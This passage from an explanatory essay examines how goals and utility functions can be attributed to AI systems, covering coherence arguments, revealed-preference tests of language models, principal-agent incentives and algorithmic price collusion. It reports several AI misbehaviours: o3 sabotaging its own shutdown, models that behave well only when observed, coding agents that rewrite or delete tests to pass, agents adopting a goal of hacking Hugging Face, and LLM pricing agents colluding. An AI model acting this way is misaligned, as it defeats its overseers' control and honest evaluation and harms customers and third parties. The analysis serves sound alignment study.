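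The best reply is that Dennett requires predictions that are reliable and plentiful, and an attribution tested in only one kind of situation has not made many. Support for a desire comes from successful predictions in situations that differ from those that suggested it, especially ones where rival desires predict something else. In the shutdown dispute, "it wants to finish its task" came from reading the model's reasoning in one setting, and it then correctly predicted what would happen under a prompt that nobody had tried. A short description that fits the record only by coincidence is unlikely to keep succeeding through many such varied trials. Continued success is therefore as good a reason to expect a goal to hold in new cases as we have for any other generalisation. Kenton and colleagues' causal test works on a similar principle.

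This reply seems right as far as it goes, but it also shows where the intentional stance stops being safe to rely on. Induction works if new situations resemble the tested ones in the respects that affect the system's behavior. An observer can vary the lamp, the prompt and the layout of the grid, but cannot easily vary whether the system is observed, because collecting evidence about its behavior requires observing it. An observer using this frame will therefore miss that a model behaves well only when watched, unless evidence from inside the model reveals it. This is one reason it matters whether the probes in the grid study read information that the model uses.

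## Agents as maximisers of expected utility

Someone who takes the intentional stance can attribute a vague desire to an agent, such as being "somewhat drawn to keys", as long as this predicts the agent's behaviour well. Decision theorists describe an agent more exactly, using a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and the probabilities of each action's possible outcomes. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probabilities.

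Suppose a delivery drone can bring a parcel on time, bring it late or lose it. We assign "on time" a utility of 1 and "lost" a utility of 0. To find the utility of "late", we offer the drone a choice between a certain late delivery and a gamble that delivers on time with probability p and otherwise loses the parcel, and we vary p until the drone is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.8, a late delivery has a utility of 0.8. A short cut over water with a 90% chance of on-time delivery and a 10% chance of losing the parcel has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This is higher than the 0.8 for a certain late delivery, so the drone takes the short cut.

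In this frame, a system is aligned if it maximises the utility function its principal intended. The drone's owner may agree that on time is better than late and late is better than lost, but assign a late delivery a utility of 0.95, in which case she would want the drone to take the slow route. The drone would then be misaligned even though it ranks the three outcomes as she does, because its utilities are spaced differently from hers.

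A drone with the right utilities can also do harm. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a pizza drone whose map mislabels a highway as the delivery address, so it puts the pizza down in traffic. A decision theorist would blame the drone's beliefs, not its goal.

### The four axioms

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences an agent must have for this description to fit. Their theorem is about lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Write L ≽ M if the agent likes lottery L at least as much as M, and L ≻ M if it strictly prefers L. The mixture pL + (1−p)N gives L with probability p and N otherwise. The theorem has four axioms:

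- **Completeness:** for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity:** if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- **Continuity:** if L ≻ M ≻ N, there are probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pL + (1−p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1−q)N. No outcome is so bad that the slightest chance of it spoils every gamble, or so good that the slightest chance of it is worth any risk.
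- **Independence:** if L ≻ M, then pL + (1−p)N ≻ pM + (1−p)N for every N and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides does not change the preference.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that

L ≽ M ⇔ Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where ω runs over the outcomes and L(ω) is the probability that L gives to ω. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for the same temperature. The agent does not have to calculate anything. It only has to choose as if it did.

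Many people do not choose this way. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais compared two decisions. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first and the 10% chance in the second. The first choice implies that

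0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0),

and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function over amounts of money fits both. These people could reply that getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than ordinary nothing. If we accept "nothing, with regret" as a separate outcome, the contradiction disappears. This way out is available for nearly any violation, and it causes trouble later.

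### Money pumps and coherence arguments

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. Suppose a travel-booking program prefers the train to the flight, the flight to the coach and the coach to the train, and will pay £1 to swap a ticket for one it prefers. It starts with a train ticket and pays £1 for the coach, £1 for the flight and £1 for the train. It ends with its original ticket and £3 less, and anyone who noticed could repeat the trades. Levine suggests that competition may select against agents like this one. The survivors would then be well modelled as maximising some objective, even if nobody designed them to.

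AI safety researchers often cite "coherence theorems", which are supposed to prove that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. These researchers argue that advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies, so they will maximise expected utility. Many add that such maximisers will probably seek resources and resist being shut down. If the argument worked, we would know something about the motives of AI systems before anyone built them.

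In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, replied that the cited theorems do not prove this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve exploitation. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. The remaining arguments, money pumps, depend on assumptions about how an agent responds to a series of offers.

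Thornley's main target is completeness. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be torn after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and it violates completeness.

An agent with a preferential gap might lose money to a money pump, but its preferences do not force it to. Suppose it has a gap between the album and the egg, and also between the album and the egg minus a dollar. It might swap the egg for the album, then the album for the egg minus a dollar, and end up a dollar worse off. It can avoid this loss by never choosing something strictly worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, it would then refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. EJT shows that an agent with transitive strict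 preferences that knows which trades are coming, and can plan ahead, never has to act against a preference to follow this policy. The best money pumps for the other three axioms, in a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, assume completeness, so they do not work on such an agent either.

This convincingly answers the claim that theorems settle the matter. It is weaker as a prediction about real systems, because the policy requires an agent to remember what it has turned down, and a language model that starts each conversation afresh may not. The policy also makes choices depend on history in an odd way. An agent offered B or A− with no history might take either, but it always takes B if it has already given up A. No utility function over eggs and albums requires that difference, but a utility function over whole histories can require it by giving a low number to "gave up the egg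 and then accepted a worse one".

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised an objection that also relies on utility functions over histories. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that, on his view, any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. Even the travel program is coherent if it assigns the highest utility to paying £3 and ending up where it started. So if we know only that an agent maximises some utility function, we cannot conclude that it will seek resources, resist shutdown or pursue anything we would recognise as a goal.

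*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses a connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah. She defines "goal-directed" behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and she thinks coherence arguments push agents toward such behaviour.

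Shah seems to be right about the logic, and Grace may well be right about what will happen. The two claims are connected by a premise about which utility functions are likely, namely that agents will mostly care about results. A developer who rewards a coding agent for passing tests gives it no credit for going round in circles, so training will tend to remove any preference for doing so. If an agent mostly cares about results, a money pump makes it lose something it wants, and the coherence argument regains much of its force. But the premise depends on how people train AI systems, so it has to be checked case by case. It is more plausible for a model trained on completed software tasks than for one trained only to imitate text. Even for the coding agent, rewards on hour-long tasks are weak evidence of what it would prefer to happen next year.

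The philosopher Adam Bales is more sceptical. Harris summarises him as rejecting three claims that would together let us predict what AI systems will do: that they will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what agents that maximise expected utility will do. One reason to doubt the first is that checking every decision for possible money pumps takes computation, and a system only needs protection from the pumps it is likely to meet. Many people choose as Allais described without going bankrupt. Thornley's policy is a counterexample to the second. The third holds only if we know the utility function, which is harder to infer from behaviour than the theorem might suggest.

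### Many goals for one policy

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility function is unique up to its scale, but only given the agent's preferences between all possible lotteries. Someone watching an AI system sees only what it did in the situations that came up. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer the reward the system was maximising from such a record. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) pointed out that a reward of zero for every outcome always fits the record, because all policies then earn the same total and whatever the system did was optimal.

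Ng and Russell ruled out this answer by adding preferences of their own. They favoured rewards that make the observed actions much better than the alternatives and that are zero in most states. These preferences are sensible, but they come from the analyst and cannot be inferred from the behaviour.

Their method also assumes that the system is good at achieving its goals. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They split an agent into a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. A perfect planner finds the best policy for R, while a human planner forgets things and procrastinates. The observer sees only π and has to infer both R and p.

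Take a scheduling assistant that keeps booking meetings at lunchtime. All of these descriptions fit:

| Planner | What the assistant wants |
|---|---|
| Always picks the best action | Meetings at lunchtime |
| Always picks the worst action | No meetings at lunchtime |
| Follows a fixed booking rule, whatever the reward | Nothing |
| Mostly competent, but misreads an empty lunch hour as free time | Meetings at convenient times |

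Most users would guess the last one, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity does not favour it. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description. Any planner and reward that together generate π are also a way of writing down π, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The first three descriptions can all be built by adding a short wrapper to that program, such as "reward whatever this program does", so they are always within a fixed length of the simplest possible answer. The last description is not guaranteed to be this short, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it will usually be longer because it also has to specify where behaviour falls short of the goal.

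To choose the sensible description, an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake. We make such assumptions about other people all the time. When someone stubs a toe and swears, nobody concludes that they wanted to stub it. It's less clear which of these assumptions apply to an AI system. The choice of description also affects what developers should do next. If the assistant wants convenient meetings but reads calendars badly, they should improve its reading, but if it wants meetings at lunchtime, better reading will only make it more effective at scheduling them.

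Different combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same choices. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that if an agent does well under a large enough range of changes to its environment, an observer who knows its utility function can recover an approximate causal model of that environment from its choices. Levine illustrates this with an agent choosing between two treatments, where a hidden variable determines which one works. Suppose treatment A cures a fraction *a* of patients when the variable is 1, treatment B cures a fraction *b* when it is 0, and neither works otherwise. An experimenter sets the variable to 1 with probability *α* and raises *α* until the agent switches from B to A, which happens when *αa* = (1 − *α*)*b*. If the agent switches at *α* = 0.25, it must believe A is three times as effective as B.

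We can infer the agent's beliefs from the point at which it switches treatments only if we know its utility function. An agent that thinks the treatments are equally effective, but cares three times as much about curing the patients who need A, would switch at the same point. Doctors using the agent would want to know whether it believes the treatments differ in effectiveness or values some patients above others.

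### Changing what actions do

Watching a system for longer in the same situation will not distinguish between goals that recommend the same actions there, but changing the situation might. In Kenton and colleagues' causal test, for example, the mouse on the ice passes only if it switches sides when the odds of finding cheese on each side are swapped.

The experimenter can change the ice as well as the cheese. Let p be the chance that the mouse ends up where it meant to go, and q the chance that the cheese is on the right. If the mouse tries to go right, it finds the cheese with probability pq + (1−p)(1−q).

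| p | q | Right succeeds | Left succeeds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Right |

The last row is the most informative. When both things change at once, the original choice is best, so a mouse that switches sides whenever anything changes will choose wrongly.

The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants. Suppose cheese arrives at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that wants only cheese then has no reason to respond to further changes in the ice. If the mouse still adjusts its choices to end up on the right, it values being there for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of intervention to distinguish what an agent values from what is only a means to it. Observation alone could not do this as long as getting cheese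 and being on the right went together.

The test also excludes systems that do well by accident. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly stops the water, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A firm, by contrast, would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

This test only partly gets around the under-determination of goals. It rules out the zero reward, but only because Kenton and colleagues assume that agents never switch policies without a reason. Under that assumption, a system with nothing to gain would never switch, so one that switches in the right pattern must want something. They also assume that agents always choose the best available policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann had declined to assume. A mouse that wants to avoid cheese but always picks the worst option for itself would pass every row of the table. The test is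 good at showing which variables matter to a system, but it can show whether the system wants more or less of them only if we assume that the system is competent.

The answer also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the experimenter leaves the cheese out of the model, the mouse's position will be labelled as the thing the mouse values. Such omissions can also affect safety. Some researchers proposed making a recommendation system maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly build such models from past clicks. If people began to respond to recommendations differently, both the model and the system's policy would change. By the causal test, such a system may be influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

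### Frozen policies and adaptation in context

A thermostat and a policy frozen after training both fail the causal test, although the processes that produced them pass. A language model is harder to classify because the result depends on what "policy" means. If the policy is the rule that maps all the text so far to the next word, the model fails, since its weights stay fixed during a conversation. But the text so far can contain evidence that the model's actions have new effects. Suppose a model is steering through a grid and someone swaps the commands for left and right. After a few moves in the wrong direction, the model may start to give the opposite commands. If the policy is instead the rule that maps its current position to its next move, that policy has adapted and the model passes.

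Kenton and colleagues do not discuss language models, but the second reading is close to how they treat the mouse. The mouse learns about the ice over repeated trials, while its learning mechanism stays the same. By that standard, a model that adapts to consequences within its context is an agent for as long as the context lasts. But it must be responding to consequences, and a model that reverses its commands because the prompt tells it to may only be following instructions.

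A model that passes in this way can have a different goal from its training process. Langosco and colleagues found a simple case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the far right, dodging obstacles competently. The training process had selected for getting the coin, but the agents had learned to go right. An observer who tested only the training process would have wrongly concluded that the agents' goal was to get the coin.

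Richens and Everitt's theorems do not establish what a language model must have learned to adapt like this. They cover only decisions that do not affect the environment, whereas a model moving through a grid changes its situation with every step. They also exclude changes of objective, which Richens and Everitt say include in-context learning, where a model picks up a new task from its prompt.

### Do language models have utility functions?

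Whether language models meet the axioms is partly a matter of experiment. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues presented models with pairs of outcomes, each described in a sentence, and asked which they preferred. They asked many times, with the options in both orders. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome x varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x), so that the chance of preferring x to y is

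P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two means are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time. A good fit means that one scale summarises thousands of separate choices.

The fit improved as models became more capable. Cyclic preferences like the travel program's became rarer, falling below 1% in the largest models. The utility of a lottery also came closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as the theorem requires. Disturbingly, several models valued human lives unequally depending on the country. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models grow, and that developers should examine and control them directly.

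The finding about cycles is the stronger part of this evidence, because thousands of answers to unrelated questions could easily have been inconsistent and mostly weren't. The evidence for completeness is weaker. The question forces a choice, so the answers of a model with a preferential gap will look like those of a model that is nearly indifferent. Thornley's method could distinguish the two by improving one option slightly and checking whether the answers shift.

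Even a perfect fit would not show that a model acts on these utilities. A film critic could rank 500 films by box-office takings without a single cycle and not care about any of them. Mazeika and colleagues found that models also tended to choose high-utility outcomes in more open-ended questions, which is some evidence that they do act on them, but a model gives up nothing by answering a question. Tests in which it must give up one thing to get another, such as purchases on a budget, would be better evidence. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures how well a utility function predicts actions, would be too.

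More basically, the answers may not be about the outcomes at all. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested surveys of models' cultural values in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). The results varied a great deal with how the researchers presented the questions, and minor changes in method could change an evaluation's conclusion. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not reliably predict its agreement on others, and prompting it to take a particular culture's perspective had erratic effects.

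Khan and colleagues studied survey answers about culture, so their results do not directly refute the fitted utilities. Both findings could be true, because a model's average answer may follow a stable scale even if individual answers flip with the wording. But averaging can also hide a bias toward an option's position. A model that always picks the first option will choose each outcome half the time once the researchers swap the order, so it will appear indifferent between all outcomes.

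For alignment, it matters whether a bad preference persists when the wording changes but the outcome doesn't. If a model undervalues some lives however the question is worded, it makes sense to say that it has the wrong utility function and to try to correct it. If the preference disappears when "saved from illness" becomes "cured", there is no wrong goal to correct, and retraining the model on one phrasing may not fix its answers to another. The model would still be unsafe to put in charge of medical priorities, because its decisions would depend on how each case was worded.

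### Wrong goals and hot messes

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, applies a similar question to failures on tasks. When a capable model goes wrong, is it consistently pursuing something its developers did not intend, or is it taking actions that serve no goal at all? The researchers ran models on the same tasks repeatedly and divided their errors into two parts. In the simplest version, with squared errors, if X is the model's result and t is the right answer, then

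average error = (average of X − t)² + variance of X.

A model's error can be split into bias, the part that is the same every time, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 14 has an average squared error of 16, all from bias. A model that outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance the model's incoherence.

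In every task and frontier model they measured, incoherence rose as models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but larger models were more incoherent in several settings. They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the persistent pursuit of a bad goal. They also think this makes it relatively more important to study training that rewards the wrong thing, since that is a source of bias.

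These results are a reason not to assume that every failure reflects a plan. They also bear on coherence arguments, because if capability reliably made systems into maximisers, one would expect the variable part of their errors (variance) to shrink at least as fast as the consistent part (bias). But incoherence is variance's share of the total error, so it can rise even when a model improves on both. If a new model cuts bias from 6 to 0.5 and variance from 2 to 1.5, its incoherence rises from 25% to 75%.

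Variance between runs is also a poor guide to what happens within a run. A shutdown test can be scored 1 if the model sabotages the shutdown mechanism and 0, the right answer, if it doesn't. When o3 sabotaged shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, the bias term was 0.79² ≈ 0.62 and the variance was 0.79 × 0.21 ≈ 0.17, so its incoherence (variance as a share of the two combined) was 21%. When a prompt asked it to allow shutdown, it sabotaged shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, and its incoherence was 93%. For any yes-or-no failure on a single task, this version of the measure equals one minus the failure rate. Rare sabotage will therefore always score as highly incoherent, even if the model carries it out deliberately and competently each time.

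Unintended goals can also persist across many systems at once. Levine cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The goal came from another AI agent rather than a human. It is hard to describe the episode as a series of nonsensical actions, although each agent may have been erratic on its own, and one incident doesn't overturn a trend measured over many tasks.

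An investigator who wants to know whether a failure came from a wrong goal could repeat the task to see how often the failure happens, and use the causal test, changing what the agent's actions do, to see whether the failure serves a goal. If a coding agent deletes a test file, for example, the investigator could arrange for deletion to leave the agent's score unchanged and for some other trick to raise it. An agent that is pursuing the score should switch to the new trick, even if it cheats in only one run out of twenty, while an agent that deletes files because it loses track of long tasks should keep deleting them at about the same rate.

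## Agents as market actors and parties to contracts

We found the drone's utility for a late delivery by offering it a series of gambles. Economists studying a shopper usually have only a record of her purchases, the prices and her budget. If she bought one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, they infer that she likes the first at least as much as the second, and they call this a revealed preference. Economists also study agents that someone has hired, and ask whether the terms of the job give the agent enough incentive to serve its employer.

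### Purchases that no goal explains

Suppose a catering program orders tea and coffee for an office. One week tea costs £2 a box and coffee £1, and the program buys two boxes of tea. The next week the prices swap, and it buys two boxes of coffee. Each time it spends £4, although two boxes of the other drink would have cost £2.

In the first week the agent bought two boxes of tea when its £4 could have bought four boxes of coffee, so it must like two boxes of tea at least as much as four of coffee. In the second week it bought two boxes of coffee when it could have bought four of tea, so it must like two boxes of coffee at least as much as four of tea. If more is better, the first choice implies that it prefers two boxes of tea to two of coffee, and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function over tea and coffee can represent both choices.

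The general condition is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. Let x_t be the bundle the buyer chose at prices p_t, and write p · x for the cost of bundle x at prices p. The buyer directly reveals a preference for x_t over x_s if x_s cost no more at the time, so that p_t · x_s ≤ p_t · x_t. Preferences also carry along chains, from x_t to x_s to x_r. GARP requires that whenever the buyer has revealed a preference for x_t over x_s, directly or through a chain,

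p_s · x_t ≥ p_s · x_s.

The preferred bundle must not have been cheaper when the buyer chose the other one. The catering program breaks this rule because two boxes of tea cost £2 in the week it spent £4 on coffee.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases satisfies the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) if and only if there is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function for which every purchase was the best affordable one. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that if a buyer passes this test, no other test of the same purchases can show that the buyer was not maximising a utility function.

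Economists use the critical cost efficiency index to measure how inconsistent a buyer's choices are. They count x_t as preferred to x_s only if x_s would have cost no more than a fraction e of what the buyer spent on x_t, and the index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. The catering program's alternatives cost half of what it spent, so its index is 0.5. A perfectly consistent buyer scores 1, but Andrews notes that an inconsistent buyer can also score 1 if a rejected bundle would have cost exactly what the buyer spent. Other indices avoid this fault by measuring how much money a trader could extract from the inconsistency, but they can change abruptly when a purchase changes only slightly.

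A violation can have an innocent explanation. The catering program may treat a high price as a sign of quality, in which case "a box of tea" is not the same good in both weeks. Passing, in turn, doesn't prove that a program has a goal. A program that always spends half its money on each drink will never violate GARP, because a buyer maximising the product of the two quantities would do the same. But the rule "split the money equally" predicts its purchases just as well without attributing any goal. Andrews also stresses that coherence does not show whether the goal is a good one.

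### Giving language models a budget

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-3.5's choices satisfied the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two goods whose prices changed each round. The task had four versions, in which the goods were the payouts of two risky assets, money now or in a month, money for itself or a stranger, and meat or tomatoes. The researchers repeated each version 100 times and gave the same tasks to people in the United States. They also simulated buyers who chose at random, 99.9% of whom violated GARP, so the model was unlikely to pass by luck.

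Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, later gave the risk and sharing tasks to four newer models. The average efficiency indices from both experiments were:

| Buyer | Two risky assets | Self or stranger |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.980 | 0.967 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| GPT-3.5, prices reworded | 0.901 | 0.698 |
| GPT-3.5, eleven fixed options | 0.843 | 0.871 |
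| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |

The rewording left the budgets unchanged. The original prompt gave the number of units one point would buy, and the new one gave the number of points one unit would cost. People also became less consistent, but their consistency fell less than the model's. Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 fell back on common phrases such as "50-50 split" when the wording became unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues found that fixed options lowered the scores of the two small models but not those of GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3, so larger models lack at least some of this fragility.

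In a newer test, reported in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between portfolios described by their expected return and its standard deviation. Every model preferred a portfolio that was better in both respects, and very few preferences were cyclic (A over B, B over C, and C over A). But adding a third, clearly worse portfolio changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two. They scored between 0.12 and 0.92 on a scale where 1 means no effect.

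All twelve models avoided risk, though to very different degrees. Buchanan and Foster summarise each model's choices as maximising

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is its standard deviation and β measures dislike of risk. Estimates of β ran from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Take a safe portfolio with a return of 8% and a deviation of 10%, and a risky one with 14% and 35%. The formula gives Qwen values of 7.5 for the safe portfolio and 9.6 for the risky one, so it takes the risk. It gives Ministral 6.1 and −2.2, so it doesn't. A client who leaves the level of risk open therefore gets the risk attitude of whichever model handles the account. Developers can change that attitude, though. By further training, Buchanan and Foster moved a Llama model close to two risk attitudes chosen in advance.

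Models are much less consistent when they judge what someone else wants, as a shopping agent has to. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models how much a person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. Someone who would pay £300 for one flight and £220 for another should be equally happy with the first flight or with the second plus £80. The models' answers showed large and persistent departures from this kind of consistency, and Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can summarise the answers faithfully.

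A model's behavior also differs from its stated goals. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models four kinds of medical case. The models estimated the probability of illness and, separately, chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The researchers then inferred the weights that best explained these choices, where the weights represent how bad a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral are relative to one another. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the inferred weights matched 82% of decisions, while the weights the model reported when asked matched 24%.

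That comparison favours the inferred costs, because the researchers chose them to fit those same decisions. But the costs also helped predict how much better the models would do when a prompt told them which costs to use (the correlation between predicted and actual improvement was 0.56). When the prompt included a probability of illness, even the model's own estimate, the models deferred less often and the implied costs changed. The revealed preference therefore seems to depend on both the model and the prompt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise warns that such results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

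### Hiring an AI system

An agent that chooses consistently may still serve an employer badly. Economists study employment, and delegation in general, as a relationship between a principal and a hired agent whose goals may differ from the principal's. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, note that delegation is useful only if the agent has some discretion, since otherwise the principal doesn't benefit from the agent's skill or knowledge. That discretion also lets an agent with different goals do harm. In this account, an agent is aligned if the best choice for itself, given the rewards and rules it faces, also serves the principal.

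Often the principal can see the result but not the work, a problem economists call hidden action. Suppose a software company rewards a coding agent with b points whenever a repair passes its tests. A careful repair passes with probability 0.9 and requires effort that the agent counts as a loss of 3 points, while a careless one passes with probability 0.6 and requires no effort. The agent will take care if 0.9b − 3 ≥ 0.6b, so the reward must be at least 10 points.

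Now suppose the agent can also rewrite the tests, which costs 1 point and succeeds with probability 0.95. Its expected gain is 0.95b − 1. This is more than 0.9b − 3 for every positive b, and the gap widens as the reward grows. No reward for passing tests will make this agent careful. The company has to protect the tests or inspect the code. (An AI system does not get tired, but if its developers penalised long outputs in training, that penalty could act like the cost of effort.)

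In other cases the agent knows something relevant that the principal doesn't, which economists call hidden information. An employer who can't tell good salespeople from bad ones may offer a choice between a modest fixed salary and a high commission. People who expect to sell a lot tend to take the commission, which reveals what they know. This works because applicants want money and have some idea of their own ability. A language model may have no stake in its pay and no accurate view of itself. Asking it directly isn't reliable either, because the models in the medical cases described their own trade-offs badly.

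Even a principal who could see everything could not write a contract that covers every case. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield start from this point in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They compare a robot and a human worker who each have to carry boxes across a room with a vase in the way. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward doesn't mention vases. The worker's contract doesn't mention vases either, but the worker walks around the vase because law and custom supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI system needs some way to fill gaps in its reward as people fill gaps in a contract. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, the model's default attitude to risk filled the gap, whether or not the client shared it.

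An employer has to take a worker's goals as given, while a developer can shape an AI system's goals. Korinek and Balwit think this difference is smaller than it looks, because parents and managers also try to instil goals, and programmers also have to work around things they cannot change. The comparison with employment fits a company that rents a finished model better than it fits the laboratory that trained it. The company can change the model's instructions, permissions and checks, but usually not much else.

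### Aligned with the operator or with society

The standard so far counts only the interests of the party who does the hiring. Korinek and Balwit therefore distinguish two kinds of alignment. A system has direct alignment if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how it affects others, and social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, counting everyone it affects.

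In their example, a man named Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network for as long as possible. The system also increases political polarisation. If Mark finds this out and carries on, the system has direct alignment but not social alignment. If he is dismayed, the system lacks direct alignment too, because he gave it a goal narrower than what he wanted. The system behaves identically in both cases, so its behaviour alone cannot show whether it has direct alignment.

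The two kinds of alignment differ because of externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who did not agree to them. Social alignment does not require a system to avoid every externality. For example, a company that wins customers with a better product hurts its competitors, but most societies want companies to compete this way.

It is also unclear what society wants. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, under modest conditions, only a dictatorship always turns individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent ranking for the group. Korinek and Balwit respond with a weaker standard, under which a system has to follow society's ranking only where people broadly agree, as they do that saving lives is good. This makes social alignment a usable standard, but people disagree about many of the harms that matter, including how much polarisation is too much.

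### Prices that nobody agreed on

Two competing sellers would both earn more if both charged high prices, but each can gain by undercutting the other. Customers are better off if the sellers fail to solve this social dilemma. Competition law bars sellers from solving it by agreement, but pricing software may be able to solve it without an agreement. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls this autonomous algorithmic collusion.

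The best-known demonstration is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano and colleagues. They set simple learning programs to compete in a simulated market. Each program saw the previous round's prices, chose a new one and gradually learned which choices earned the most. It knew nothing about the market and could not send messages. The researchers measured the result as

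Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 if the sellers compete fully and 1 if they earn as much as a single owner would. With two sellers, Δ was typically between 0.7 and 0.9.

High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. So the researchers forced one program to cut its price after learning had finished. The other cut its own price in response, and over the next few rounds both prices returned to their earlier level. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is what keeps a cartel together. But learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds, which would be impractical for most shops.

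Language models need far less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The prompt told each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents could read the price history and leave notes for their future selves. Prices rose well above the competitive level, and small changes in the prompt's wording affected how far they rose. Agents told not to undermine profitability charged more than agents told that a lower price usually sells more. The agents' notes often expressed concern about price wars, and the researchers' analysis suggests that this concern helped keep prices high.

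Researchers have since found related behaviour in other kinds of market. *Institutional AI* (2026) starts from a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models chose how much of several products to sell. Without exchanging messages, the firms divided the market by specialising in different products.

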